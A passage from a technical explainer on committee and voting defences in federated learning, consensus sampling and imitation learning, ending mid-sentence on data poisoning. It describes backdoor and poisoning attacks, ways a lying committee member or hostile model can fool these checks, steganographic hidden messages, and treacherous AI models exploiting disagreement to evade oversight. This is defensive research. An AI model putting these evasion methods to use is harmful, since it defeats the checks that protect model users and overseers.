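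Fresh data may also explain why, in the test of stopping rules, a rule based on the policy's true performance did worse than the vote, even though true performance should be the best possible basis for stopping. Kurutach and colleagues explain that this rule was too cautious and ended practice so early that the policy explored less, which left the simulators with poorer data to learn from.

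## Committees that screen updates in federated learning

In federated learning, participants train a shared model without pooling their data. A central server sends the current model to the participants, called clients, which may be a few hospitals or millions of phones. Each client trains the model on its own private data and sends back only the changes to the weights. The server averages these changes, applies them and starts the next round. Because the server never sees the data, a dishonest client can submit a change that damages the model or plants a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. For example, a backdoored image classifier might label cars with striped backgrounds as birds but classify other images correctly.

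The clients also hold the data needed to check the changes, so several designs form a committee from the clients. The committees described so far had to handle mistakes by their models, but not deliberate deception. A dishonest client on a committee can approve every attack and reject every honest update. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including lying.

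### Comparing gradients with the committee's own

Committee Mechanism based Federated Learning (CMFL), a method from 2021, replaces the central server with a committee that changes every round:

1. Some clients, chosen at random from those not on the committee, download the current model. The committee members download it too.
2. Both groups compute a gradient from their own data. The training clients send theirs to every committee member.
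3. Each member measures how far each submitted gradient is from its own.
4. The committee ranks the training clients by similarity and averages the gradients of the top 40 percent.
5. A randomly chosen member proposes the result, and it takes effect if more than half of the committee arrives at the same one. Otherwise another member proposes.
6. Training clients from the middle of the ranking form the next committee.

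If $g_k$ is the gradient of training client $k$, and $g_c$ that of committee member $c$, a committee of $C$ members gives the client the score

$$s_k = \frac{C}{\sum_{c} \lVert g_k - g_c\rVert^2},$$

which is 1 divided by the average squared distance. Suppose that, for a single weight, the gradients of three committee members are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Four training clients submit the following gradients:

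| Client | Gradient | Average squared distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 1.1 | 0.04 | 27.3 |
| B, honest | 1.3 | 0.12 | 8.6 |
| C, honest with unusual data | 0.2 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| D, attacker | −1.0 | 4.03 | 0.25 |

If the committee accepts the top two, the combined gradient is 1.2. A plain average of all four would be 0.4, because the attacker's gradient cancels much of the others. But the committee also drops client C, whose data may contain something the model has not learned yet.

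The designers therefore proposed a second rule that instead accepts the gradients with the lowest scores. They tested both rules on handwriting, tweets and lines from Shakespeare. Without attackers, accepting dissimilar gradients gave the fastest learning and the highest accuracy, ordinary federated learning came second, and accepting similar gradients came last. Under the similarity rule, many clients never contributed to the model. The dissimilarity rule more often accepted gradients from clients for which the model was still inaccurate.

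When 10 percent of the clients were malicious, the similarity rule instead reached the highest accuracy of all the methods compared, and the dissimilarity rule did as badly as ordinary federated learning. In the example, the dissimilarity rule would accept C and D, whose average is −0.4, and move the weight the wrong way. Using this faster rule is risky because a developer can't know in advance whether anyone will attack.

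The attacks in these tests were crude. The malicious clients shrank their gradients by a random factor between 0.5 and 1, replaced them with zeros, or reversed their direction. None of them tried to imitate an honest client, and the designers left backdoors as an open problem.

The similarity rule also accepts a fixed 40 percent of the gradients regardless of their quality, so it rejects 60 percent even when nobody attacks. If 70 percent of the training clients are malicious, at least a quarter of the accepted gradients come from attackers, because the honest clients supply only 30 percent of all gradients. In the experiments, accuracy fell sharply once the share of attackers, the share of accepted gradients or the size of the committee became too large.

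Some attackers also got onto the committee. Having a few there did no harm and slightly improved accuracy, because their gradients were so far from all the honest ones that honest clients received nearly equal scores. This gave honest clients with unusual gradients a better chance of acceptance. When too many attackers were on the committee, the scores no longer separated honest clients from malicious ones.

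A member that lies selectively could do more damage, because the score depends on an average. Suppose the third member in the example reports a squared distance of 100 for each honest client and 0.01 for D. The average distance is then over 33 for A and 2.4 for D, so D, the attacker, ranks first. The experiments don't seem to have included this kind of lie. Taking the median of the three reported distances would keep D last in this example, since both honest members place it last.

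### Filters that need no committee

A server can also screen gradients by comparing them with one another. The simplest filter takes the median of the submitted values for each weight. With nine gradients of +1 and one of −100, as in the earlier example of averaging, the median is +1. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum, a method from 2017, adds up the squared distances from each gradient to its nearest neighbours and keeps only the gradient with the smallest total. Multi-Krum averages several gradients with the smallest totals.

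In the CMFL experiments with attackers, Multi-Krum came second to the similarity rule. The median was steady but less accurate, and the trimmed mean failed against two of the three attacks. Krum's accuracy fluctuated because each update came from a single client. These filters' mathematical guarantees depend on how many clients are honest.

These filters count every submitted gradient as a vote, so an attacker needs many clients rather than seats on a committee, and may be able to create fake ones. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) describes an attack on a network of 3,400 clients learning to read handwriting. The attacker hijacked 11 of them and added 837 fake ones, at an estimated cost of $1,100. Malicious clients then made up 20 percent of the total, and accuracy under Multi-Krum fell by 13.5 percentage points to 74.0 percent. A committee drawn at random from the same clients would, on average,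 contain the same proportion of fake members.

Similarity may also be a poor way to judge updates. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020), a survey with its own experiments, compared several ways of spotting malicious updates from clients that work together. When up to 20 percent of the clients were malicious, discarding updates far from the average gave the worst results. Judging an update by the accuracy of the resulting model seemed to protect best.

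### Elections that an attacker can win

Some of the CMFL researchers had used accuracy to score updates in an earlier design. In *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020), each committee member tests a submitted update on its own data, and the median of the members' accuracy figures is the update's score. A blockchain, which is a shared, tamper-resistant record, stores qualifying updates. The clients with the best scores can then form the next committee, but no client serves twice in a row.

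Without attackers, screening by committee reduced accuracy only slightly. In a simulation with 900 devices learning to recognize handwritten characters, accuracy with a committee was 89.3 to 90.0 percent, depending on how many devices took part in each round. Ordinary federated learning reached 90.0 to 90.4 percent, and training on all the data in one place reached 91.3 percent. When some clients submitted random noise and malicious committee members gave those updates scores of 90 to 100 percent, the committee method tolerated a much larger share of attackers than median aggregation or ordinary federated learning did.

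Li and colleagues argue that an honest majority on the first committee keeps attackers out permanently, because a bad update needs the votes of a dishonest majority and only clients with good updates win seats. But attackers can submit good updates until they hold a majority of seats, and only then attack. If they perform as well as honest clients, their share of the seats depends on chance. Li and colleagues calculated the risk of attackers gaining a majority this way among 1,000 clients, and found that it becomes noticeable only when more than half of all clients are malicious.

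That conclusion depends on the size of the committee. Suppose 20 percent of the 1,000 clients are malicious and the committee has ten seats. The attackers win a majority of at least six seats in about 0.6 percent of elections. With a new election every round, the chance that this happens at least once in 100 rounds is about 46 percent. With 40 seats, the attackers would practically never win a majority. Winning one once may be enough to keep control, because a dishonest majority can give its allies the highest scores and so choose the next committee. The blockchain keeps old models, so the honest clients could go back to one from before the attack if they noticed it in time.

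*Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) lists other attacks that dishonest committee members can attempt: leaving out updates from selected clients, adding bogus ones, and reconstructing private data from the updates they receive. Many federated systems prevent this reconstruction with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates, but a committee that scores individual gradients needs to see each one.

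### Voting on the combined model

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, avoided this conflict by having clients vote on the new shared model instead of on each other's contributions. The method works with secure aggregation and runs as follows:

1. The server combines the updates from ten randomly chosen clients into a new model.
2. It sends the new model and the last 21 accepted models to ten randomly chosen voters.
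3. Each voter runs the models on its own labelled data. For every class, it records the share of examples that belong to the class but receive another label, and the share that wrongly receive the label of this class.
4. The voter calculates how these error rates changed from each model to the next. It votes to reject if the newest change is unusual compared with the earlier ones.
5. If the number of rejections reaches the veto threshold, the server discards the new model and restores the last accepted one. Otherwise it keeps the new model.

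For example, a voter might hold 500 photographs. Each of the last 20 updates changed the number wrongly labelled "bird" by one or two. If the newest model raises that number by nine, the voter rejects it, even if overall accuracy has barely changed and none of the voter's photographs shows a car with a striped background. The method relies on the backdoor also changing how the model labels other images.

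A voter decides whether the newest set of changes is unusual by treating each set as a point and measuring how isolated the newest point is compared with its nearest neighbours. It rejects the model if the newest point is more isolated than the average for recent accepted models. The server can save time by using the next round's training clients as voters, because a client that approves the model can start training it immediately. Sending the old models takes about 200 megabytes per voter, which compression could reduce to about 20.

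Restoring the old model removes the fault, but it also discards the honest clients' updates from that round. It doesn't identify the attacker, because the server sees only the combined update. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten clients per round, at least one attacker takes part in 67 percent of rounds. If every attack is detected, the server will discard two thirds of all rounds, so the attackers will slow training even though none of their changes survive.

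### Setting the veto threshold when some voters lie

Let $n$ be the number of voters, $d$ the number of dishonest ones and $q$ the veto threshold. Dishonest voters can do two kinds of harm. They can all reject a good model, so the threshold must be higher than their number. They can also all approve a faulty model, in which case only the $n-d$ honest voters are left to reject it, so the threshold can't be higher than that. Together,

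$$d < q \le n-d.$$

With ten voters and two liars, any threshold from 3 to 8 works. With five liars, none does.

This assumes that every honest voter judges correctly. In practice, a client may have too few examples of the affected class to notice a fault, or may mistake an ordinary change for one. Suppose only a share $s$ of the honest voters judge correctly. When the model is faulty, $s(n-d)$ of them reject it. When the model is good, the liars and the mistaken honest voters both reject it. The condition becomes

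$$d + (1-s)(n-d) < q \le s(n-d).$$

With ten voters, two liars and $s = 3/4$, six of the eight honest voters judge correctly. A good model receives up to four rejections and a faulty one receives at least six, so the rejection threshold must be 5 or 6. With a third liar, only a threshold of 5 works. If half the honest voters are mistaken, no threshold works even without liars.

The formula assumes that every round matches the average. If each of the eight honest voters is right with probability ¾, independently of the others, a threshold of 5 lets a faulty model through 11 percent of the time and blocks a good one 32 percent of the time. A threshold of 6 reverses the two rates. The number of dishonest voters also varies. When the server draws ten voters from 100 clients, 20 of them dishonest, five or more of the voters are dishonest about once in 40 rounds, enough to block a good model at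 a threshold of 5 even if no honest voter makes a mistake.

Honest voters may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. If they often miss subtle faults but rarely raise false alarms, more thresholds are workable. For example, if each honest voter missed faults a quarter of the time but never objected to a good model, a threshold of 3 would keep the two liars from rejecting a good model on their own, and a faulty model would get through only about 0.4 percent of the time.

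In Andreina and colleagues' design, the server keeps a new model unless enough voters reject it, so a client that loses its connection counts as approving. Training can therefore continue when phones drop out, but an attacker who can disconnect honest voters can get a model accepted without any votes for it.

### Detection and false alarms

The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One client tried to make the model label cars with striped backgrounds as birds, and none of the voters had such pictures. The model was already over 90 percent accurate when the test began. The table shows the results with a veto threshold of 5. The ranges cover three splits of the data, in which the server held 10, 5 or 1 percent.

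| Who judges the model | Attacks missed | Good models rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Server alone | 0% | 11.4–19.3% |
| Ten clients | 0% | 2.1–2.9% |
| Clients and server | 0% | 2.9–4.3% |

The server alone also detected every attack, so the committee's advantage here was in avoiding false alarms. The server's false alarm rate averaged about 15 percent, and the committee's averaged 2.6 percent. If ten clients each raised false alarms independently at the server's rate, at least five would do so at once in about 1 percent of rounds. The committee's rate may have been higher than that because the clients made some of the same mistakes, or because each had less data than the server and was less reliable.

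Perfect detection is weaker evidence than it seems, because each setting involved at most 15 attacks. A method that missed one attack in ten would still catch all 15 about a fifth of the time. The researchers also calculated how many lying voters the vote could tolerate, but did not test it with any.

On handwritten characters, the clients detected every attack and raised no false alarms at any veto threshold from 3 to 9. That attack was easier to notice because it changed the label of a whole class. However, the method is sensitive to how many old models the clients examine. When they looked back over 10 updates instead of 20, they missed every attack on the handwriting model. When they looked back over 30, the 10 clients missed up to 60 percent of the attacks on the photograph model. A developer who can't stage realistic attacks would find it hard to choose how many old models the clients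 should examine.

An attacker who knows the method can run the same test in advance and submit a faulty update only if it passes on the attacker's own data. The server alone missed a third of these adaptive attacks in two of the three ways of dividing the data. The clients alone missed 11 percent (probably one in nine) in one division and none in the others, and the clients and server together missed none. The attacker can't test the update on the other clients' data, which contains different pictures. Even so, as many as half the voters missed the fault in some of these updates. Andreina and colleagues estimate that ten voters could tolerate up to three liars at that miss rate, but their estimate only requires the honest voters who see the fault to outnumber the liars. It doesn't account for honest voters who mistakenly reject good updates.

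The vote works poorly early in training, when the model is improving so fast that even honest updates cause large changes in the error rates. Voters may reject these updates and delay learning, so the researchers switched the vote on only after about 500 rounds. They planted backdoors at rounds 100 and 300 to see whether leaving the early rounds unprotected was dangerous. The backdoors disappeared from the photograph model within about one round because later updates overwrote them, but they faded more slowly from the handwriting model. The vote caught all but one of the attacks made after it began.

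Because voters look for sudden changes, a fault that gets past one vote may be harder to catch afterwards. The faulty model joins the accepted models that voters compare new ones against, and if the next model has the same fault, the error rates will hardly change. The server can't restore a clean version unless it has kept older models and someone finds out which are clean.

### Later attacks and defences

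The main criticism of BaFFLe since then has been that a careful attacker can avoid the side effects it checks for. In *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker can keep the faulty model as accurate on the voters' data as an honest one. They also object that discarding whole models requires extra rounds of training.

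Their alternative examines each client's model separately, without a vote. The server runs the model on a small set of clean examples and records how much its outputs differ between each pair of examples. A backdoor tends to change this pattern even when the final labels stay correct. The server removes clients whose patterns are unlike the others', then repeats the comparison, because removing obvious attackers makes the remaining ones easier to detect. Across 30 kinds of attack, the method averaged 97.6 percent on a score that penalizes both missed attackers and false alarms. But the server must see every client's model, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent, and more than half the clients must be honest.

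In *Trusted Aggregation (TAG)*, Lavond, Cheng and Li (2024) also do without a vote. They use a small set of trusted examples to estimate the most that an honest client's training could change the model's outputs, and exclude clients whose updates exceed that limit. This protected the model even when 40 percent of the submitted updates were malicious. A committee may be unnecessary if the server has good data of its own.

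However, detectors that judge individual clients can reject many honest ones. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), which proposes a competing method, tested three such detectors (FLAME, BackdoorIndicator and FreqFed) against several backdoor attacks on five image datasets. The detectors wrongly flagged between 7 and 39 percent of the honest clients and missed between 4 and 31 percent of the malicious ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with BaFFLe's false alarm rate, because a BaFFLe false alarm discards every client's work for that round.

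Recent papers treat such false alarms as a danger in their own right. *FedSurrogate* (2026) aims to keep them rare, because excluding an honest client with unusual data can noticeably weaken the model. According to *StratFL* (2026), defences against covert attacks fail either because they let bad updates in or because they remove all the bad ones but keep too few honest ones to show which way the weights should move. In an extreme case where nine of ten clients are malicious, even a perfect filter would leave the model only one client to learn from.

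Adding an agreement step to an existing filter doesn't always help. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) uses the consensus process of a blockchain as an extra defence. On one data set, this defence raised the final accuracy of a model under attack from 84 to 89 percent with Krum, and from 73 to 84 percent with Bulyan, a stricter filter built on similar ideas. On another data set, it lowered the accuracy with Bulyan from 83 to 80 percent.

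*C-PFL* handles unusual clients differently. A changing committee, made up of the clients that have contributed most, validates updates to a shared part of the model, and each client then adapts a second part to its own data. A client whose updates the committee often rejects can still get a model that suits it. The method beat six others that adapt models to individual clients, by up to 2.9 percent without attackers and up to 7.0 percent when 40 percent of the clients were malicious.

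*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) describes the newest of these committees to address both privacy and lying. Each client splits its update and a sample of its data into random-looking pieces and sends them to several computers. No single piece reveals anything, but the computers can jointly calculate how accurate one client's model is on another client's data. Each update's weight in the combined model depends on these accuracy scores. On CIFAR-10, the method outperformed earlier ones by up to 50 percent against attackers who knew how it worked.

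For each update, Choi and colleagues draw a separate committee of $2m+1$ clients, where $m$ is the number of malicious clients in the whole network. Honest members are therefore in the majority even if every malicious client is on the same committee. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, each committee needs 21 members. BaFFLe draws ten voters at random, which does not guarantee an honest majority.

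A committee with an honest majority can still reach the wrong verdict. If these 21 members voted as in BaFFLe and included all ten liars, the only workable veto threshold would be 11, and every honest member would have to notice the fault. The larger committee helps more in a typical draw, which includes about two liars. If three quarters of the 19 honest members judge correctly, any threshold from 7 to 14 works, compared with 5 or 6 for a committee of ten with two liars. The wider range leaves room for an unlucky draw or a few extra mistakes.

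Drawing the test data from the clients also keeps it up to date. If a new hospital joins with different patients, its records can become part of the checks, whereas a fixed set of public examples would still represent the old patients. When Choi and colleagues changed the clients' data during training from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, earlier methods lost up to 30 percent in accuracy or stopped improving, while their method adapted.

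## What can be proved when only some members are trustworthy

The condition $d < q \le n-d$ stops dishonest voters from deciding the outcome only if the honest ones can recognize a faulty update. But a model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture, a technique called steganography, or plant a weakness in a long program. Researchers have proved that no practical inspection of the output can reliably reveal such things. A committee can still offer a mathematical guarantee if some of its members are trustworthy, even if nobody knows which ones.

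### Outputs that several models could have produced

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) examine how likely each model was to produce an output, rather than the output itself. Anyone who runs a language model can calculate this probability by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens. A model that has hidden a message in a picture gives that picture a far higher probability than ordinary models do.

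The consensus sampling algorithm uses $k$ models. The developer chooses $s$, the number of models assumed to be safe, and $R$, the maximum number of draws.

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and have it produce an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to this output.
3. Take the mean of the $s$ smallest probabilities and divide it by the mean of all $k$. Accept the output with a probability equal to this ratio.
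4. After a rejection, start again. After $R$ rejections, abstain.

Suppose there are three models, two of them safe. If all three give an output a probability of 0.02, the mean of the two smallest probabilities and the mean of all three are both 0.02, so the output passes at once. If the probabilities are 0.000001, 0.000001 and 0.03, the mean of the two smallest is 0.000001 and the mean of all three is about 0.01, so the output passes only about once in 10,000 draws.

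The proof is short. Let $p_{(1)}(y) \le \dots \le p_{(k)}(y)$ be the models' probabilities for output $y$, sorted by size. A round draws $y$ with a probability equal to the mean of all $k$, then accepts it with the ratio from step 3. When we multiply the two, the mean of all $k$ cancels, so one round returns $y$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y).$$

For any output, the mean of the $s$ smallest probabilities can't exceed the mean for the $s$ safe models, whatever the other models do. Summing over all unsafe outputs and $R$ rounds shows that the chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. If two safe models each produce something unsafe once in a million outputs, and $R$ is 10, the committee does so at most once in 100,000, even if the third model is hostile. The bound holds for every possible set of outputs, so nobody has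 to define "unsafe" in advance.

The proof assumes that each model's reported probabilities match those it actually uses to draw its outputs. Suppose a hostile model always produced the same harmful program but reported a probability of 0.000001 for it, the same probability that the two safe models assign. The three reported probabilities would be equal, so the program would pass at once. The developer therefore needs to run the models and calculate the probabilities, not accept figures from an outside party.

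The guarantee is also only as good as the safest $s$ models. An attacker has to plant a backdoor in more than $k-s$ models for it to get through. But Kalai and colleagues point out that some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, work on many models at once. On such a prompt every member's risk is high, so a limit of $R$ times that risk gives no protection.

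### The price in abstentions

Each round succeeds with probability

$$Z = \sum_y \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y),$$

so the algorithm abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$. If $Z$ is 0.3 and $R$ is 10, that is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 percent. More draws mean fewer abstentions but a weaker guarantee. The table shows both for $Z$ = 0.3, with risks as multiples of the average risk of the $s$ safest models.

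| Maximum draws $R$ | Chance of abstaining | Risk limit for any $Z$ | Risk limit for $Z$ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 16.8% | 5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 10 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.08% | 20 | 3.3 |

The last column is $[1-(1-Z)^R]/Z$, which never exceeds $1/Z$. It levels off because extra draws make the algorithm answer more often without changing which answers are more likely. A developer can estimate $Z$ from the share of draws that pass. Kalai and colleagues prove that any rule that abstains less often than this one must have a higher worst-case risk multiple.

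Hostile members can lower $Z$ by giving ordinary outputs very low probabilities. They can lower it only so far if most of the models are safe and the safe ones overlap enough. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 if they behave identically and 0 if they never produce the same output. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the algorithm abstains after R draws with probability at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 35 percent when R is ten. Without a safe majority, the safety bound still holds, but hostile members may be able to force an abstention every time.

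Good models may overlap very little. Suppose two models agree on everything except a stylistic choice, such as which of two punctuation marks to use. One picks the first mark 90 percent of the time and the other picks it 10 percent. If the choice comes up once, their overlap is 0.2. If it comes up ten times independently, the overlap falls to about 0.002, although every text is harmless. It falls much less if each model keeps to the style it started with, as good language models tend to do. Even so, models trained with identical methods overlapped little on long texts in earlier experiments.

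Kalai and colleagues suggest designing models to overlap, though they leave this mostly to future work. For example, several large models could each write a short hint for the same small, trusted model, which would then write the output. The outputs would differ less in wording than if the large models wrote them directly.

The main test of consensus sampling used images from three sources. Two produced ordinary images with the model Janus-Pro-7B, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials at each setting. It abstained in 37 percent of the trials with one draw, 23 percent with two, 10 percent with three and none with four.

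This was an easy test because the two safe sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. The hostile source's pictures also stood out as much as possible, because it gave probability 1 to its own picture and 0 to everything else. Here $Z$ is about one half, so the theory predicts abstention rates of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.3 percent, and the measured rates are consistent with that. With only 30 trials, the true rate of hidden messages could be as high as 12 percent, although the theory predicts a rate close to zero.

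### Using consensus sampling as a gate

Consensus sampling screens outputs, so it can screen an update only when the proposed change, such as a code patch, a training example or a label, is itself a model's output. It can't directly screen a gradient that a client computes from its data, because no model assigns that gradient a probability.

Labels are short, so overlap is rarely a problem. In the example from the start, three models put the probability of phishing at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. With $s$ = 2, each round returns "phishing" with probability 0.45 and "genuine" with probability 0.15, and otherwise rejects the draw. With a limit of three draws, the algorithm abstains 6.4 percent of the time. But a quarter of the labels it returns are "genuine", whereas an ordinary majority vote would always choose "phishing". This randomness is a drawback for a label that a person could check. The method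 is more useful for patches and written training examples, which are long enough to contain something hidden.

The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, but training may need thousands. If each of 10,000 training examples has up to a one in 100,000 chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe could be nearly 10 percent. Hidden information can also build up across examples. Kalai and colleagues show that the untrusted models can convey at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits through each output, or about 3.5 bits when $R$ is 10. Over 10,000 examples, the total could reach 35,000 bits, enough for a few pages of text.

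### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful. Its variant, Reliable Consensus Sampling, keeps the outputs it has rejected. After $R$ rejections, it shortlists up to $s$ outputs that came closest to passing. For each, it adds up the $k-s$ largest probabilities, and it returns the output with the largest sum.

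The risk bound gains a term:

$$\text{risk} \le R\,\mu + (1-Z)^R\,\rho.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average risk of the safe models, and $\rho$ is the probability that an output from the shortlist is unsafe. The paper argues that the second term becomes negligible as $R$ grows, but it doesn't show that $\rho$ is smaller than 1. With $Z$ = 0.3, $R$ = 10 and safe models that fail once in a million outputs, the first term is 0.001 percent and the second could be as high as 2.8 percent. Fifty draws would make the second term tiny, but with that many draws the original algorithm would almost never abstain either. The bound is weakest when overlap is low, which is also when abstentions are a problem.

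The final choice can also favour a hostile model, because such a model can most easily raise the largest probabilities. Suppose the shortlist contains a harmless output with probabilities 0.02, 0.02 and 0, and a harmful one with probabilities 0.000001, 0.000001 and 0.03. The algorithm returns the harmful output because its largest probability is 0.03, compared with 0.02 for the harmless one.

The paper's simulations show the downside of this. When safe models were in the majority, the original algorithm returned a safe model's response in 20.4 percent of runs and abstained in 71.8 percent. The other 7.8 percent returned an unsafe model's response, if the paper counts abstentions in the total, as its discussion implies. The new version returned a safe model's response in 82.9 percent of runs and an unsafe model's in the other 17.1 percent. When the unsafe models worked together, their share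 rose from 15.6 to 32.1 percent.

There were about four times as many safe responses and twice as many unsafe ones. That may be a good trade-off for a chatbot, because users get no answer when it abstains. It looks worse for a gate on updates, since abstaining just leaves the system unchanged.

### Acting only as far as the models agree

A committee that can't agree might also ask a person and learn from the answer. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) analyses an imitator, a program that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. If the demonstrator's job is to approve or reject updates, the imitator learns to do the same. Each member of its committee is a model of the demonstrator that predicts how likely the demonstrator is to take each possible action.

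At every step, the imitator does the following:

1. Give each model a weight, which is its starting weight multiplied by the probabilities it gave to the person's past actions, scaled so that all the weights add up to 1.
2. Rank the models by weight. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and take the action with that probability.
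4. With whatever probability is left over, ask the person to act.

Suppose three plausible models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to the person approving an update. The lowest probability is 0.6 for approval and 0.1 for rejection, so the imitator approves the update 60 percent of the time, rejects it 10 percent and asks the person the other 30 percent. If a fourth plausible model assigned approval a probability of zero, the imitator would never approve the update without asking.

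The guarantees assume that one of the models describes the person exactly. If this true model starts with weight $w$, it remains plausible forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. The reciprocal of its weight starts at $1/w$, and the expected value of that reciprocal never rises, because on average the person's actions favour the true model. The chance that the reciprocal ever exceeds $1/\alpha$ is therefore at most $\alpha/w$. As long as it doesn't, the true model's weight is at least $\alpha$, which is enough to count as plausible. If $w$ is 0.001 and $\alpha$ is 0.00001, the true model remains plausible with probability at least 99 percent.

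While it stays there, the imitator is never more likely than the person to take a given action on its own, so it never takes an action that the person would never take. If the person takes an action with probability $p$ and the imitator asks with probability $\theta$, the action happens with probability at most $(1+\theta)p$, including the times when the person takes it after being asked. For $p$ = 0.01 and $\theta$ = 0.3, this bound is 0.013.

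Over a long sequence of steps these factors multiply, so a guarantee about whole sequences of events requires the questions to become rare. They do, because each question arises from a disagreement between plausible models, and the answers shift weight away from the models that were wrong. If $\theta_t$ is the chance of asking at step $t$ and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

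The sum is finite, so the chance of asking must shrink towards zero, although the questions may never stop altogether.

The bound is far too loose to plan with. In a toy example, the imitator recommended restaurants to the clients of a travel agency, using 531,441 possible models of the agent. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem limits the sum to about $2\times10^{50}$. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run. A client needed a recommendation in about 12,300 steps of each run, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4 percent of recommendations. No client left, although clients in this example leave when the recommendations stop matching their tastes.

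Cohen and colleagues also prove that sequences of events that would be very unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely with the imitator, provided the environment responds the same way to both. The theorem is useful mainly for events that the person would practically never cause, because its bound on the imitator's chance of causing an event falls extremely slowly as the person's chance falls. With two actions and the values of $w$ and $\alpha$ above, the theorem guarantees a chance below 1 percent only for events that the person would cause less than once in $N$ tries, where $N$ has millions of digits.

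### Is the true model in the set?

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen, 2021) presented the method as a defence against treacherous models, which predict the person correctly until a wrong prediction would serve some aim of their own. A treacherous model can't make the imitator take a harmful action if even one sound model in the plausible set gives that action zero probability. Alignment researchers discussed the proposal at length, and most of their objections concern whether a real system could meet the proposal's assumptions.

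Paul Christiano described a bad case in a comment on the post. Suppose there are $N$ models with equal weight, all but one of them wrong, and each wrong model disagrees with the others on a different decision. The imitator has to ask every time, and each answer eliminates only one model. The number of questions therefore grows like $1/w$, where $w$ is the correct model's starting weight. Christiano put that weight below $2^{-10^{14}}$ for an exact model of a person. Cohen replied that real models wouldn't be arranged this way, and that early on at least half of the wrong models would probably fail on any given observation, so a question would eliminate many at once.

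Vanessa Kosoy suggested a rule that lets the imitator ask less often. Suppose the treacherous models have a combined starting weight of at most $\epsilon$, and the true model has at least $\delta$. The imitator can then act without asking whenever the models that favour one action outweigh those that favour the other by more than $\epsilon$, because the treacherous models can't produce such a lead alone. In a simplified setting, the number of questions grows roughly like $\log(1/\epsilon) + \epsilon/\delta$. If $\epsilon$ is 1 percent and $\delta$ is 0.01 percent, the second term is only 100. Christiano agreed with the calculation but thought $\epsilon/\delta$ could well be $2^{100}$ or more.

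Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, pointed out that a committee of 100 neural networks takes about 100 times as much computing power as one. If only one training run in 10,000 produces a sound model, the committee needs about 10,000 members, and more if the runs tend to fail together. Cohen answered that any method for finding the best model has to consider many others first, so keeping the runners-up takes little extra computation. That is true of a method that compares a list of models, but Demski noted that deep learning instead adjusts one network step by step.

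Demski also doubted that any realistic set would contain a model good enough to stay in it. Suppose a sound model has learned how the person judges invoices, and several treacherous ones have learned how the person judges newsletters. If a long run of newsletters arrives, the sound model may lose so much weight that it drops out, and the treacherous models can then agree on something harmful. Cohen replied that some sound model will always be the best available, and that the theorem covers all steps together, so the true model doesn't face a fresh risk of dropping out at every step. But the theorem applies only to an exact model. Cohen and colleagues say that assuming the set contains one is infeasible in many settings, and they leave approximate models to future research.

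The decisive objection for Demski was that a treacherous model can use disagreement to control when the imitator asks for help. A self-driving car, for example, might hand over control in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. Cohen answered that a model that disagrees wrongly loses its weight once the person has acted, and that asking extra questions at random times would make the timing less informative. Demski still thought a clever enough model could exploit any such channel. The problem is less severe for a gate, since an update can usually wait until a person has time to review it.

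Researchers also disagree about whether advanced imitators would be dangerous at all. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that such imitators could cause human extinction and conclude that all six are flawed. In *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) propose a related principle for reinforcement learning, "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

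### One poisoned example, one vote

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data that models learn from instead of corrupting the models directly. Training each member on separate data limits the damage, as it protected individual records in PATE. Levine and Feizi (2020) use this approach to prove an exact guarantee in *Deep Partition Aggregation*.

A fixed calculation, called a hash function, turns each training example into a number that assigns it to one of $k$ slices. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. They train one classifier on each slice, and the class with the most votes wins. The hash depends only on the example, so adding or deleting one example can't move any other to a different slice. It changes only one slice and therefore at most one vote.

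A changed vote narrows the winner's lead by at most two, because the winner loses one vote and the runner-up may gain it. Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$. The result stays the same as long as the number of added and deleted examples is at most

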